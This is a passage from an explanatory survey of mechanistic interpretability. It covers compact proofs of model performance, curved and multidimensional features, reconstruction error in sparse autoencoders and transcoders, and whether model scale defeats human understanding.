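For x between 0 and 0.1, the terms after x³/6 add up to less than 0.000005. A reader can prove this without calculating each term, because they all follow the same formula. Similarly, a simulation might add up the pull of 200 distant stars on a planet, but one line of code in a loop computes every pull. In the network example, the 200 contributions come from 200 weights, and there may be no formula that connects them. The sum is hard to understand because of this lack of a rule, not because the quantities are continuous.

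The program that runs a language model is a binary with a fully documented instruction set, and a patient reverse engineer could recover all of its logic. The engineer could then trace any answer through billions of exactly defined operations and still have no idea why the model gave it. If the weights are in the same file as the code, they are part of the binary, and the binary is as opaque as the network.

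A binary is tractable to the extent that its programmers built it from reusable rules, so binaries have no general level of tractability that networks lack. Comparing networks with binaries only makes sense for binaries built this way.

### Proving that a small network works

Trying to prove something about a whole network tests how far its small contributions follow a rule. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* for transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 models from different random starting points. Each had one single-head attention layer, a 32-dimensional residual stream and no MLP layer. On average, the models gave the right answer for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

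Olah allowed an exception for attention-only models, so the vocabulary is not a problem here. The mechanism is also simple. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If an input contains 30, 29 and two much smaller numbers, then 30 gets about 77 per cent of the attention and 29 gets about 23 per cent. The model favours 30 through this larger weight, without ever testing whether 30 is greater than 29.

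Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into proofs. Each proof combines a calculation on the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the model's accuracy can't be lower than the result. If the explanation leaves out part of the network, the calculation has to assume that this part reduces accuracy as much as it could. They tried 102 proof strategies and measured the length of a proof by the amount of arithmetic it takes. The table shows three of these strategies, with averages over the 151 models.

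| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Only inputs with at most three different numbers, with the network split into its separate routes | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The same, but assuming the worst about the smaller numbers as a group | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first shortcut, which used knowledge of how the network's parts fit together, is a good result for interpretability. It reduced the work by a factor of about four million and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next shortcut reduced the work by a further factor of 16 but lowered the guarantee by 25 points. Strategies whose work would grow even more slowly with the size of the model guaranteed as little as 28 per cent, and some guaranteed practically nothing.

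*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats proofs like these as a way to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism, since a good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short calculation. One could test a perfect dictionary the same way, by measuring how much it shortens the best available proof of a given guarantee.

### Noise that cancels for no known reason

The biggest problem for Gross and colleagues was the part of the network that looked like noise. The head's attention scores form a table with a row and a column for each number. A single pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly all of this table and is about 620 times as strong as the next. In the model they examined most closely, what remained after they removed the main patterns could shift two scores in the same row relative to each other by no more than 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes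 its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the remainder is too small to change which number scores higher.

Proving that the remainder is harmless is much harder without computing the whole table. The table is the product of four matrices, each with a small remainder. Anyone who doesn't know how these remainders combine has to assume that they reinforce each other as much as possible. One method that assumes this gave a limit of 43 instead of 1.85, which is too high to rule out that the model gives 24 a higher score than 30. A method that needs less computation gave 2,732, several times the difference in score between 0 and 63. Multiplying out the matrices shows that the remainders don't reinforce each other like this, but it doesn't explain why.

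Gross and colleagues found a better shortcut for this table, but they suspect that many networks have no short, readable explanation for why small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

Numerical software also contains patternless errors, because a computer rounds the result of almost every operation. But a published standard limits the rounding error of each basic operation, and programmers can choose methods that keep the total small. This makes it possible to prove things about such programs, and Gross and colleagues cite several machine-checked proofs, including one for an implementation of the exponential function. Ordinary training reduces a neural network's errors on its training data, but it does not select for errors that are easy to bound.

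This is a more serious problem for guarantees than for understanding. The two-sentence explanation of the head is nearly correct, and measuring the noise is enough for someone who only wants to know how the model usually behaves, but not for someone who needs to know that it never does a certain thing. A perfect dictionary would help very little, because the noise comes from how the matrices combine and not from any unnamed feature.

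Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case proofs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for networks with random weights, calculating a network's average output from its weights with less computation than running it on a sample of inputs. Trained networks remain an open problem. According to the paper, separating their structure from their randomness will probably require access to their training history, which a list of the finished network's features would not contain.

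*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a way to extend the worst-case approach by deriving proofs from a dictionary automatically. Previously, researchers had to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. The method gives meaningful limits for a single MLP layer, but the limits for the whole model are too loose to guarantee anything. The error in an MLP layer comes from all the features except the strongest one at each neuron, which is the same problem as with the 200 weak features.

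*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) finds circuits in vision models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous range of inputs. For language models, Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a dictionary can depart from the layer it stands in for when synonyms replace the original words. They work one layer at a time because the verification software can't yet handle a full model.

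### What makes a representation linear

The definition of a perfect dictionary assumes that every feature is a direction and varies only in strength. It isn't obvious how the day of the week would fit this definition. A network could represent the days with seven directions, or it could place them around a circle, as Nanda's network did with numbers.

Olah discusses such cases in "What is a Linear Representation? What is a Multidimensional Feature?", another note in the July 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He says that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run two claims together, one that features have a single dimension and the other that they behave linearly. He now calls a representation linear if it has two properties:

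- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their separate vectors.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature is more strongly present, its vector gets longer but keeps the same direction.

Features arranged on a circle can still be added and scaled. If Monday is at (1, 0) and the other days follow at steps of about 51 degrees, Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). The network can add this vector to those of other features, and it can represent a weaker Tuesday as (0.31, 0.39). The angle gives the day and the length gives the intensity. Olah describes every point on such a curve as lying on a ray from the origin, so that any change in meaning is a change in angle.

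He thinks linearity matters much more than the number of dimensions. If some features are multidimensional, most existing methods will need little change, and the work might even get easier. If representations turn out not to be linear in this sense, it is "back to the drawing board", because basic questions such as how to think about weights would be open again. Each finding below can therefore be tested by whether the feature has both properties. A dictionary with multidimensional entries can represent any feature that does, but a feature that lacks either one would call the idea of a dictionary into question.

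Giving each curve a single dictionary entry might make the work easier. If a network represents two quantities as curves in six dimensions, and each quantity has 150 possible values, a separate entry for every value makes the connections between them a grid of 22,500 virtual weights. One six-dimensional entry for each curve reduces that to a grid of 36 numbers. Olah says he isn't at all confident his definitions will last.

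### Days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, reported circles of this kind for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The researchers found them by using sparse autoencoders to look for representations that do not break down into separate one-dimensional features. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to do sums with days and months, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. The researchers describe the circles as causal, meaning the models' answers depend on them.

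They also found that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time. Olah had suggested a similar test for whether something is one curved feature or several straight ones. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, he would take that as some evidence for a single continuous feature. A dictionary can easily represent the circles, with one two-dimensional entry for the day and another for the month.

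A pure circle would have trouble with uncertainty, though. If a flight leaves on either Monday or Wednesday, the average of the two arrows points exactly at Tuesday, with a length of 0.62. A reader would mistake this for a weak Tuesday, and a later layer with only the circle as input couldn't distinguish the two. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines such cases in Llama-3.1-8B, using 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," and disputes that the days form a ring. Spokes would be seven ordinary features, one for each day, which even a dictionary of one-dimensional features could list. Rings and spokes are both compatible with Olah's two properties, so the dispute is about how many entries the dictionary needs, not whether a dictionary is possible.

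### Counting the characters in a line

The most detailed study of a curved feature, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025), explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line. Many documents have a fixed line width, and a model that continues such a document has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. This is difficult because the model's input is a list of tokens, which doesn't directly give the length of the line. In the paper's main example, the line can hold 50 characters and already has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which needs ten with its punctuation, so the model has to break the line.

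When the researchers took the average activation vector for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variation. A single direction in the residual stream still explains 98.5 per cent of the variation in the count, so the count can look like an ordinary feature. The dictionary had ten features for the curve. Each covered a stretch of it, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the two or three active at any moment were enough to locate the count.

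The curve is a compromise. Giving each count its own dimension would use 150 dimensions. Putting all the counts on one straight line would either crowd neighbouring counts together or make the vector for 150 far longer than the vector for 1.

A curve also lets the model compare two counts. The model has to detect when the current count is close to the line width, and an attention head compares two vectors by a kind of multiplication. Plain numbers would not work, because a line with 42 of 50 characters gives 42 × 50 = 2,100, while a line with 30 of 80 gives 2,400, although the first is nearly full and the second has plenty of room. With curves, the head can rotate one so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The match is then strongest shortly before the end of the line, whatever the width. The model uses several such heads with different offsets because a single head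 couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by changing the activations. When they deleted the six dimensions in an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. They also replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for a different count, at the last two tokens in three early layers. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they made the replacement only within the six dimensions.

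This curve also passes Olah's test. The position along it gives the count, and the researchers treat the length of the vector as the model's confidence in that count. A dictionary of ordinary one-dimensional features had already captured the curve fairly well, but it broke a single quantity into many pieces with many interactions between them, which the researchers call a "complexity tax".

How the researchers found the mechanism supports the view that vocabulary comes first. They began by probing and altering activations without looking at the dictionary features, and made little progress because, as they later realised, they were testing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They used the features to find the right quantities. However, ten correct labels such as "35 to 55 characters" did not reveal the rotation, which they found by studying the weights of the attention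 heads. They also warn that this kind of analysis takes a lot of researchers' time and is hard for concepts less orderly than a count.

### Whether a complete list is unique

Curved features may be common. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues found curves or curved surfaces for ages, temperatures, days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026). When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

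They analyse activations as sums of points on curved surfaces. An ordinary feature is the special case where the surface is a ray. This model keeps Olah's first property but doesn't require the second. They don't claim that real networks fit it exactly, and they admit that they call these shapes manifolds, the mathematical term for smooth curves and surfaces, partly out of convention and partly out of hope.

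In principle, a sparse autoencoder could represent each curve with a small, fixed group of entries. The researchers trained five types of sparse autoencoder, and none did so consistently. The autoencoders spread each curve over many overlapping entries. On the curve for calendar years, some entries responded to the last digit and became active once a decade, while others responded to the decade. Someone could label every entry correctly without noticing that the years form a curve.

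Grouping the entries afterwards helps somewhat. Entries that tended to be active together, or to exclude each other, often belonged in the same group, whereas similar direction was not a reliable sign. Using these activity patterns, Bhalla and colleagues recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and discovered one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the method as a workaround because many entries have mixed roles, which blurs the groups.

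Curves also make it less clear which list of features would be complete and correct. Three arrows at 120 degrees to one another can reproduce every point on a circle as a weighted sum with positive weights. The same arrows all turned by 10 degrees work equally well. Two dictionaries could therefore both reproduce the activations exactly without sharing a single entry. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points disagree. A dictionary with one entry for the whole circle would avoid the problem, so a perfect dictionary probably has to allow such entries.

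If someone edits a model by strengthening a dictionary entry that stands for one stretch of a curve, the activation moves off the curve, into a region the model may never normally use. Bhalla and colleagues think this may explain why changing a single feature often has weak or erratic effects. A multidimensional entry would make it possible to move the activation along the curve, as the researchers did between Wednesday and Thursday.

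### A representation that a dictionary can't absorb

At least one known representation breaks the second property. Csordás, Potts and colleagues describe it in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024). A recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, reads a sequence one token at a time and must keep everything it remembers in one fixed-size vector. The researchers trained such networks to memorise and then repeat a sequence of tokens.

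They expected each position in the sequence to have its own set of dimensions, and it did in networks with 128 or more units. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, learned only a different solution, in which the size of a token's vector shows its position. Decimal numbers work similarly. The number 0.472 stores the digits 4, 7 and 2 in order, and the place of each digit depends only on how much it contributes to the total. Multiplying a digit's contribution by ten moves the digit to another place, rather than making it a more intense version of the same digit in the same place.

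The researchers compare the result to an onion, because the tokens lie in layers and any direction cuts through several layers. The usual way to test a representation is to edit a particular set of dimensions and see whether the output changes as expected. This test can't isolate one token here, because no set of dimensions is specific to that token.

Multidimensional entries don't solve this problem. In a simplified version of the onion, "B in first place" and "B in second place" would be the same direction at different lengths, so a weighted sum couldn't distinguish B in second place from a faint instance of B in first place. A reader who knew the scheme could still decode the vector by identifying the largest layer, subtracting it and repeating. The network therefore has a vocabulary, but it has to be read with this procedure rather than as a weighted sum.

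The onion shows that networks can learn such representations, but it is weak evidence that large language models do. It was the only solution found in very small networks on an artificial task. Larger networks found a linear solution, although the researchers say those networks were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms. A transformer also keeps a separate vector for every position in the text, so it has less need to compress a whole sequence into one vector. Still, most current tools look for linear structure and would not identify an onion. A dictionary trained on such a representation would probably fail to reproduce part of it, and that part would count as reconstruction error.

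## What current dictionaries leave unexplained

Existing dictionaries for large language models all leave some reconstruction error, while a perfect dictionary would by definition leave none. Today's errors therefore count against the idea only if they show that a perfect dictionary is impossible, not just that nobody has found one yet.

Zero error is easy to achieve if the entries don't have to mean anything. In two dimensions, the entries (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) can reproduce any vector exactly. For example, (3, −2) is three times the first plus twice the fourth. The same method works with 8,000 entries for a residual stream with 4,000 dimensions. But these entries are just the coordinates again, which have no clear meanings. A perfect dictionary must express the whole vector as a sum of entries that each stand for one thing. If part of the vector can't be written that way,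 the model has no perfect dictionary.

### Measuring the error

The simplest measure compares the size of the error with the size of the activation. If the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary returns (3, 3), the error is (0, 1). Its squared length is 1, compared with 25 for the activation, so the dictionary misses 4 per cent. Researchers usually average this over many texts, measure activations from their mean, and call the result the fraction of variance unexplained. According to Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's 2024 dictionaries for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, leaving up to 35 per cent unexplained.

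A second measure is how much worse the model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this in 2024 with a dictionary of 16 million entries for GPT-4. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

The two measures can disagree badly, because how much of an activation a component makes up may not reflect how much it affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two components. One, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, was made of directions that affect which words the model is likely to produce. When researchers swapped this component for another concept's, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the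 much larger remainder did this in only 5 per cent. The researchers published the experiment themselves and used a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication. But the experiment shows why a reader can't tell from a figure such as "10 per cent unexplained" whether a dictionary has missed something important.

### A predictable part and an unpredictable part

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what the error consists of. They used published dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1, and tried to predict each error vector by multiplying the activation by a fixed matrix.

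Engels and colleagues divide a dictionary's error into linear error, which a matrix can predict from the activation, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. This is informative because the two can have different causes. Suppose an activation has three coordinates, and the dictionary has features for the first two but none for the third. The error is then always the third coordinate, so a matrix that keeps this coordinate and discards the others predicts it perfectly. If the dictionary instead has all the right features but underestimates two of them whenever they occur together, no fixed matrix can predict the error exactly, because it depends on the combination.

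They fitted the matrices on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000. Depending on the dictionary, a matrix explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variation in the error. It explained less for dictionaries with more entries because, in the middle layers of both Gemma models, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, but nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as long as the number of active entries did. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat, though there were too few dictionaries to be sure. Large and small dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens.

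Shi and colleagues give the curve fitted to the total error in layer 20 of the larger Gemma model:

fraction unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^(−0.317)

By this formula, a dictionary with 16,384 entries leaves 31 per cent of the variance unexplained, and one with about a million leaves 22 per cent. Each ninefold increase in size roughly halves the excess over 18.6 per cent, but the unexplained share never falls below that floor. The floor is the best quantitative evidence that larger dictionaries of the same kind will never be complete. However, it is extrapolated from dictionaries of finite size, and a slightly different curve might fit the same data without a floor.

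If linear error consists largely of missing features, a new autoencoder trained on it should find them. Engels and colleagues took a dictionary whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equal in size and trained a new autoencoder on each. The autoencoder trained on linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 per cent for the one trained on nonlinear error. A language model was also about five percentage points better at describing the first autoencoder's entries. These differences are in the expected direction but small. Both autoencoders left more than half the variance unexplained, so the linear error is unlikely to be simply a set of features that a larger dictionary would capture.

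A test based on length separated linear from nonlinear error more clearly. Suppose two features point in perpendicular directions and have strengths 2 and 3 when present. The squared length of the activation is 4, 9 or 13, depending on which are present, and the dot product with (2, 3) gives exactly these numbers. More generally, if a vector is a sum of nearly perpendicular features that rarely occur together, a weighted sum of its coordinates should predict its squared length well. The prediction was almost perfect for whole activations. It was less accurate for nonlinear error than for linear error, which suggests that nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features.

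### Errors that the autoencoder makes itself

Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources: features missing from the dictionary, a dense component of the activation that no short list of features can capture, and mistakes the autoencoder introduces. They suspect that linear error comes mostly from the first two and nonlinear error mostly from the third.

To check this, they needed activations with known contents, so they passed a dictionary's own reconstructions, which are sums of known entries, back through the autoencoder. They hid some entries to simulate missing features. They also added random noise, either before the autoencoder to simulate a dense component or after it to simulate the autoencoder's errors. Their estimates correlated with the true amounts of noise at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built the artificial activations from random directions,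 so it depends on real activations resembling the dictionary's reconstructions.

If Engels and colleagues are right, the constant nonlinear error comes largely from the autoencoder, so it is weaker evidence against a perfect dictionary than the linear error is. Their fitted curve levels off above the nonlinear error, which implies that some linear error would remain in even the largest dictionary, once no features were missing.

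One result doesn't fit this account well. Researchers kept a dictionary's directions but used a slower, more careful method to choose which entries to activate and how strongly. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5 per cent but barely changed the nonlinear part, which should have shrunk if it came from choosing entries badly. It might instead come from slightly wrong directions, which a better choice of entries can't correct.

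Nonlinear error also affects the model's predictions. Adding either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction improved predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. This doesn't show that the network itself represents anything in the nonlinear part, because correcting the autoencoder's mistakes would improve predictions too.

Shi and colleagues repeat these findings in their 2026 survey but interpret them more cautiously. The original paper's abstract describes about half of the error vector as linearly predictable. Shi and colleagues point out that the statistic behind this claim is an average that gives each coordinate equal weight, however much error it contains, so it may not equal the predictable share of the total error. They add that a predictable error need not consist of interpretable features.

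### Replacement models and error nodes

Errors in a single layer can look small, but they accumulate when researchers replace many layers at once. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer of an 18-layer language model with a cross-layer transcoder, but kept the attention layers. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With 10 million features, the average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent. On tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, the replacement model made the same prediction half the time. The confidence limit kept easy predictions from inflating this figure. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent.

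To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back what the dictionary misses at every layer and token, so that the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt. The graph represents these additions as error nodes. An error node influences later features but has no inputs of its own, so a reader who traces an answer back to one can't trace it any further.

The researchers use two scores to measure how much this matters. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only the influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. The table compares cross-layer transcoders with transcoders trained separately for each layer, using the same model and number of features.

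| | Cross-layer transcoder | Separate transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Average number of steps from prompt to output | 2.3 | 3.7 |

Long paths lower the stricter score because each step can add error. If each step gets 80 per cent of its input from features, 64 per cent of the influence is free of error after two steps and 41 per cent after four. The cross-layer transcoder does better largely because its paths are shorter. Even with it, 39 per cent of the influence passes through at least one error node.

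Averages also hide some complete failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and misspellings, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see features for refusal but could not trace what had activated them. This gap is worrying because disguised requests are the sort of input a safety auditor would want to understand.

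In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method to investigate a range of Haiku's abilities. They judged that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing this figure directly with the others because it measures something different. In its summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic acknowledges that even on short, simple prompts the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

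### The right output by the wrong route

A replacement can also reproduce a model's activations exactly but compute them differently. Two sorting programs may return the same list by different methods, and a reader who studied only one would wrongly predict the effect of editing the other. Ameisen and colleagues accept that zero error on all the training text would not rule out such a difference between the replacement and the model.

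Transcoders have to match the original model after every layer, which limits how far they can diverge from its computation. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program. Anthropic agrees about this limit in a 2025 note on a toy model of unfaithfulness, published in its online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread. But it says one can clearly construct cases where a transcoder still diverges, and gives an example involving absolute values and repeated data.

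When training data repeats the same pattern, a transcoder can match a layer on that data but give wrong outputs on other inputs. As an extreme example, suppose a layer takes three numbers and outputs their absolute values, but in the training data the numbers are always (1, −1, 1) or all zero. A transcoder can reproduce these outputs exactly with a single entry that computes (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/3 and writes the result to all three outputs. Training favours this solution because it uses fewer active entries than handling each number separately. If someone then changes the input from (1, −1, 1) to (−1, −1, 1), the layer still outputs (1, 1, 1), but the transcoder outputs (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

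Perfect labels for the activations would not reveal this mistake, because the activations before and after the layer are correct throughout the training data. A reader would have to test unusual inputs or examine the network's own weights.

Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the model takes. In one example, separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthening each other over several layers. The cross-layer version replaced this chain with features in the first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction.

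Ameisen and colleagues tested how faithfully the error-corrected replacement matches the original model by making the same change to both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error but did slightly worse on this test, so reducing that error doesn't guarantee better predictions of what an edit will do.

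### Features too rare to find

In "The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?", another of his July 2024 notes for Anthropic, Olah gives a reason why dictionaries might be incomplete. One of Anthropic's dictionaries had found 13 million features, including some for neighbourhoods of San Francisco. But Claude can also discuss small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or at least 1.3 billion. The model may also have many features for memorised passages of text.

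A feature for something rare, such as a particular coffee shop, would be hard to find with current methods. Shi and colleagues report that researchers commonly train a dictionary for one layer of a small Gemma model on 500 million tokens. A coffee shop mentioned once in a billion tokens would probably not appear in that data. Even if it appeared a few times, an entry for it would barely reduce the average error, so training would tend to use the entry for something more common. In one experiment with artificial data, some dictionaries explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. Olah thinks features below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough that makes dictionary training far more efficient.

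Olah's count assumes that a model has a separate feature for each thing it represents. A model might instead represent a coffee shop by combining features for cafés, the neighbourhood and parts of the shop's name. It could then represent a billion places with far fewer features. Olah presents his argument as a possibility, and nobody has counted these features directly.

Very rare features alone are also unlikely to explain the size of the reconstruction error. Suppose a dictionary lacks 1.3 billion features, each of which occurs once in a billion tokens. On average, only 1.3 of them would be active on each token, compared with about 60 active entries in the Gemma dictionaries that Engels and colleagues studied most closely. Unless the missing features were unusually strong, they would account for only a few per cent of the variance. A dictionary could therefore lack most of a model's features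 and still have a small error. An error of 20 per cent or more probably has other causes as well, such as moderately rare features.

### What the residue might be

The part of the error that comes from the network rather than the autoencoder could be features not yet found, features whose shape doesn't fit the dictionary, or activity that isn't made of features. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as dictionaries grow, though all three could be partly true.

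| Explanation | Who has suggested it | Error as ordinary dictionaries grow | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered features | Olah | Keeps falling, but slowly | New entries have clear, increasingly rare meanings |
| Features of another shape | Bhalla and colleagues, for curves; Engels and colleagues, as one possibility | Levels off, or falls only as many entries divide up each feature | Entries of a suitable shape do better with the same number of entries |
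| No features | Gao and colleagues, as one possibility | Levels off | No other kind of meaningful entry removes the floor |

There is good evidence that undiscovered features account for some of what current dictionaries leave unexplained. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers identified entries in a large dictionary that had no close counterpart in a smaller one. Adding them to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by about 10 per cent. But some new entries evidently divide existing features into smaller pieces. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them. They found none, and the features that were active became narrower as the dictionary grew.

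Splitting the network's weights instead of its activations may help separate these effects. In a 2026 study that Shi and colleagues review, researchers divided the weights of a four-layer language model into simple components. When they varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders for the same model, the number in use rose with the size of the dictionary. One would hope to see a stable count if the components were real units of the network. However, the researchers could still find combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal drastically changed the output, so there was still an unexplained remainder.

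Some features certainly have another shape, such as the curves for character counts and calendar years, but it is unclear how much of the error they cause. Shi and colleagues note that a curve doesn't by itself imply a permanent floor on the error, because an ordinary dictionary can approximate it ever more closely as entries are added. A dense component, meaning a feature active on nearly every token, would be harder to deal with, because a penalty on active entries can mean that the autoencoder reaches a lower training loss by leaving the feature out. Such a feature could still have a clear meaning and belong in a perfect dictionary.

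Gao and colleagues suggested that the floor might come from something like random noise in the activations. They trained dictionaries on pure noise and found that the error fell very slowly as the dictionaries grew. At the rate they measured, a dictionary ten times as large removes about 9 per cent of the error on noise, compared with about 45 per cent on activations from GPT-2 small. Noise mixed into real activations would therefore look much like a floor. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that real activations contain such noise. Dense or curved features could produce a similar result.

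A transformer computes the same activations every time it reads the same text, so "noise" here would have to mean a by-product of the weights that has no description shorter than its own numbers, like the remainder that Gross and colleagues struggled with in their proofs. Researchers could test whether the residue matters by replacing the residue on one text with the residue from a similar text. If predictions hardly changed, a reader could safely ignore it, and a dictionary without it would be perfect for practical purposes. If predictions got much worse and no other kind of entry could capture the residue, that would be strong evidence that a perfect dictionary doesn't exist for that model. A reader could still store the residue as a list of numbers beside the features, but that list would just be an error node.

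## Scale: whether size alone would defeat a reader with a perfect dictionary

A large model could be too big for people to understand even with a perfect dictionary of its features. There might be too many features to read, too many connections between them to check, or no account of the whole model short enough for a person to use. These problems need separate answers. For example, reading a long list of features mostly takes labour, but the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features.

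### Ten million features and a hundred trillion pairs

In 2025 Olah and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was training transcoders with tens of millions of features, and worried that it would eventually need billions. The table shows what these feature counts would mean for someone who spends one minute on each feature and works 2,000 hours a year. The last column uses two bytes per virtual weight.

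| Features | Working years to read them | Ordered pairs | Storage for all the virtual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 83 | 10¹⁴ | 200 terabytes |
| 1 billion | 8,300 | 10¹⁸ | 2 million terabytes |

Reading ten million features would take 83 people a year, which is a large project but not an unheard-of one. Big programs are about as long. A web browser's main program file can realistically take up 200 megabytes, enough for about 50 million instructions at an average of four bytes each. So the number of features doesn't by itself make a network harder to read than a binary, at least until it reaches the billions.

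Checking the 10¹⁴ pairs would take much longer, more than 800 million working years at one a minute. But this overstates the problem, because the virtual weights all follow from the features' input and output directions. If the residual stream has 10,000 dimensions, ten million features have 20 million such directions, or 200 billion numbers. A computer can calculate all of one feature's connections with about 100 billion multiplications, which modern hardware does quickly, so nobody needs to store all the weights.

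The main difficulty is telling the useful weights from interference, and even after that, too many might remain to read. If about 2.4 per cent of the weights provided most of the benefit, as in Turner's tiny language model, that would still be 2.4 trillion of the 10¹⁴ weights.

The share of feature pairs with a useful connection might well shrink as models grow. An instruction in a program refers to only a few places in memory, so a program twice as long has roughly twice as many links. If features were similar, with perhaps 100 useful inputs each, ten million features would have a billion useful connections and a billion features would have 100 billion. If the share stayed constant instead, the larger model would have 10,000 times as many useful connections as the smaller one. Researchers could test which is closer to the truth by counting the useful connections per feature in models of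 different sizes, which would be much more informative about scale than the raw number of pairs.

### Whether a short account has to exist

In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that size would defeat the reader for a different reason. They say interpretability researchers want a description of a huge model that is detailed but that a person can still grasp and work with. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it unlikely that anyone could distil the model's behaviour into a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If somebody could, the model might never have needed to be so complex. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if there were simple rules for recognising pedestrians in images, people would have solved the problem ages ago.

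Simple counting supports part of this. There are about 10^2,400 possible one-kilobyte messages, but the number of possible one-terabyte files has more than two trillion digits, so almost none of those files could be reconstructed from a paragraph-length message.

People understand a browser in the sense that they can find a short, correct account of whichever part they ask about, even though nobody could reconstruct the browser from a paragraph. A network would be tractable in the same sense if a reader could get such accounts on demand, however long they were in total.

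Some things are hard to compress but easy to understand. A telephone directory with a million entries can't be made much shorter, yet one sentence explains how to use it. A language model that has memorised millions of facts might be partly like this. If so, a perfect dictionary would help a great deal, because its labels would make the entries legible. It would help much less if the model's size came from sums of small contributions that follow no common rule.

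Conversely, a short description can be useless. A program of a few thousand lines could train a network to play chess against itself. Rerunning it with identical settings would produce an identical network, so the program completely describes the network, but it doesn't explain why the network moves its bishop.

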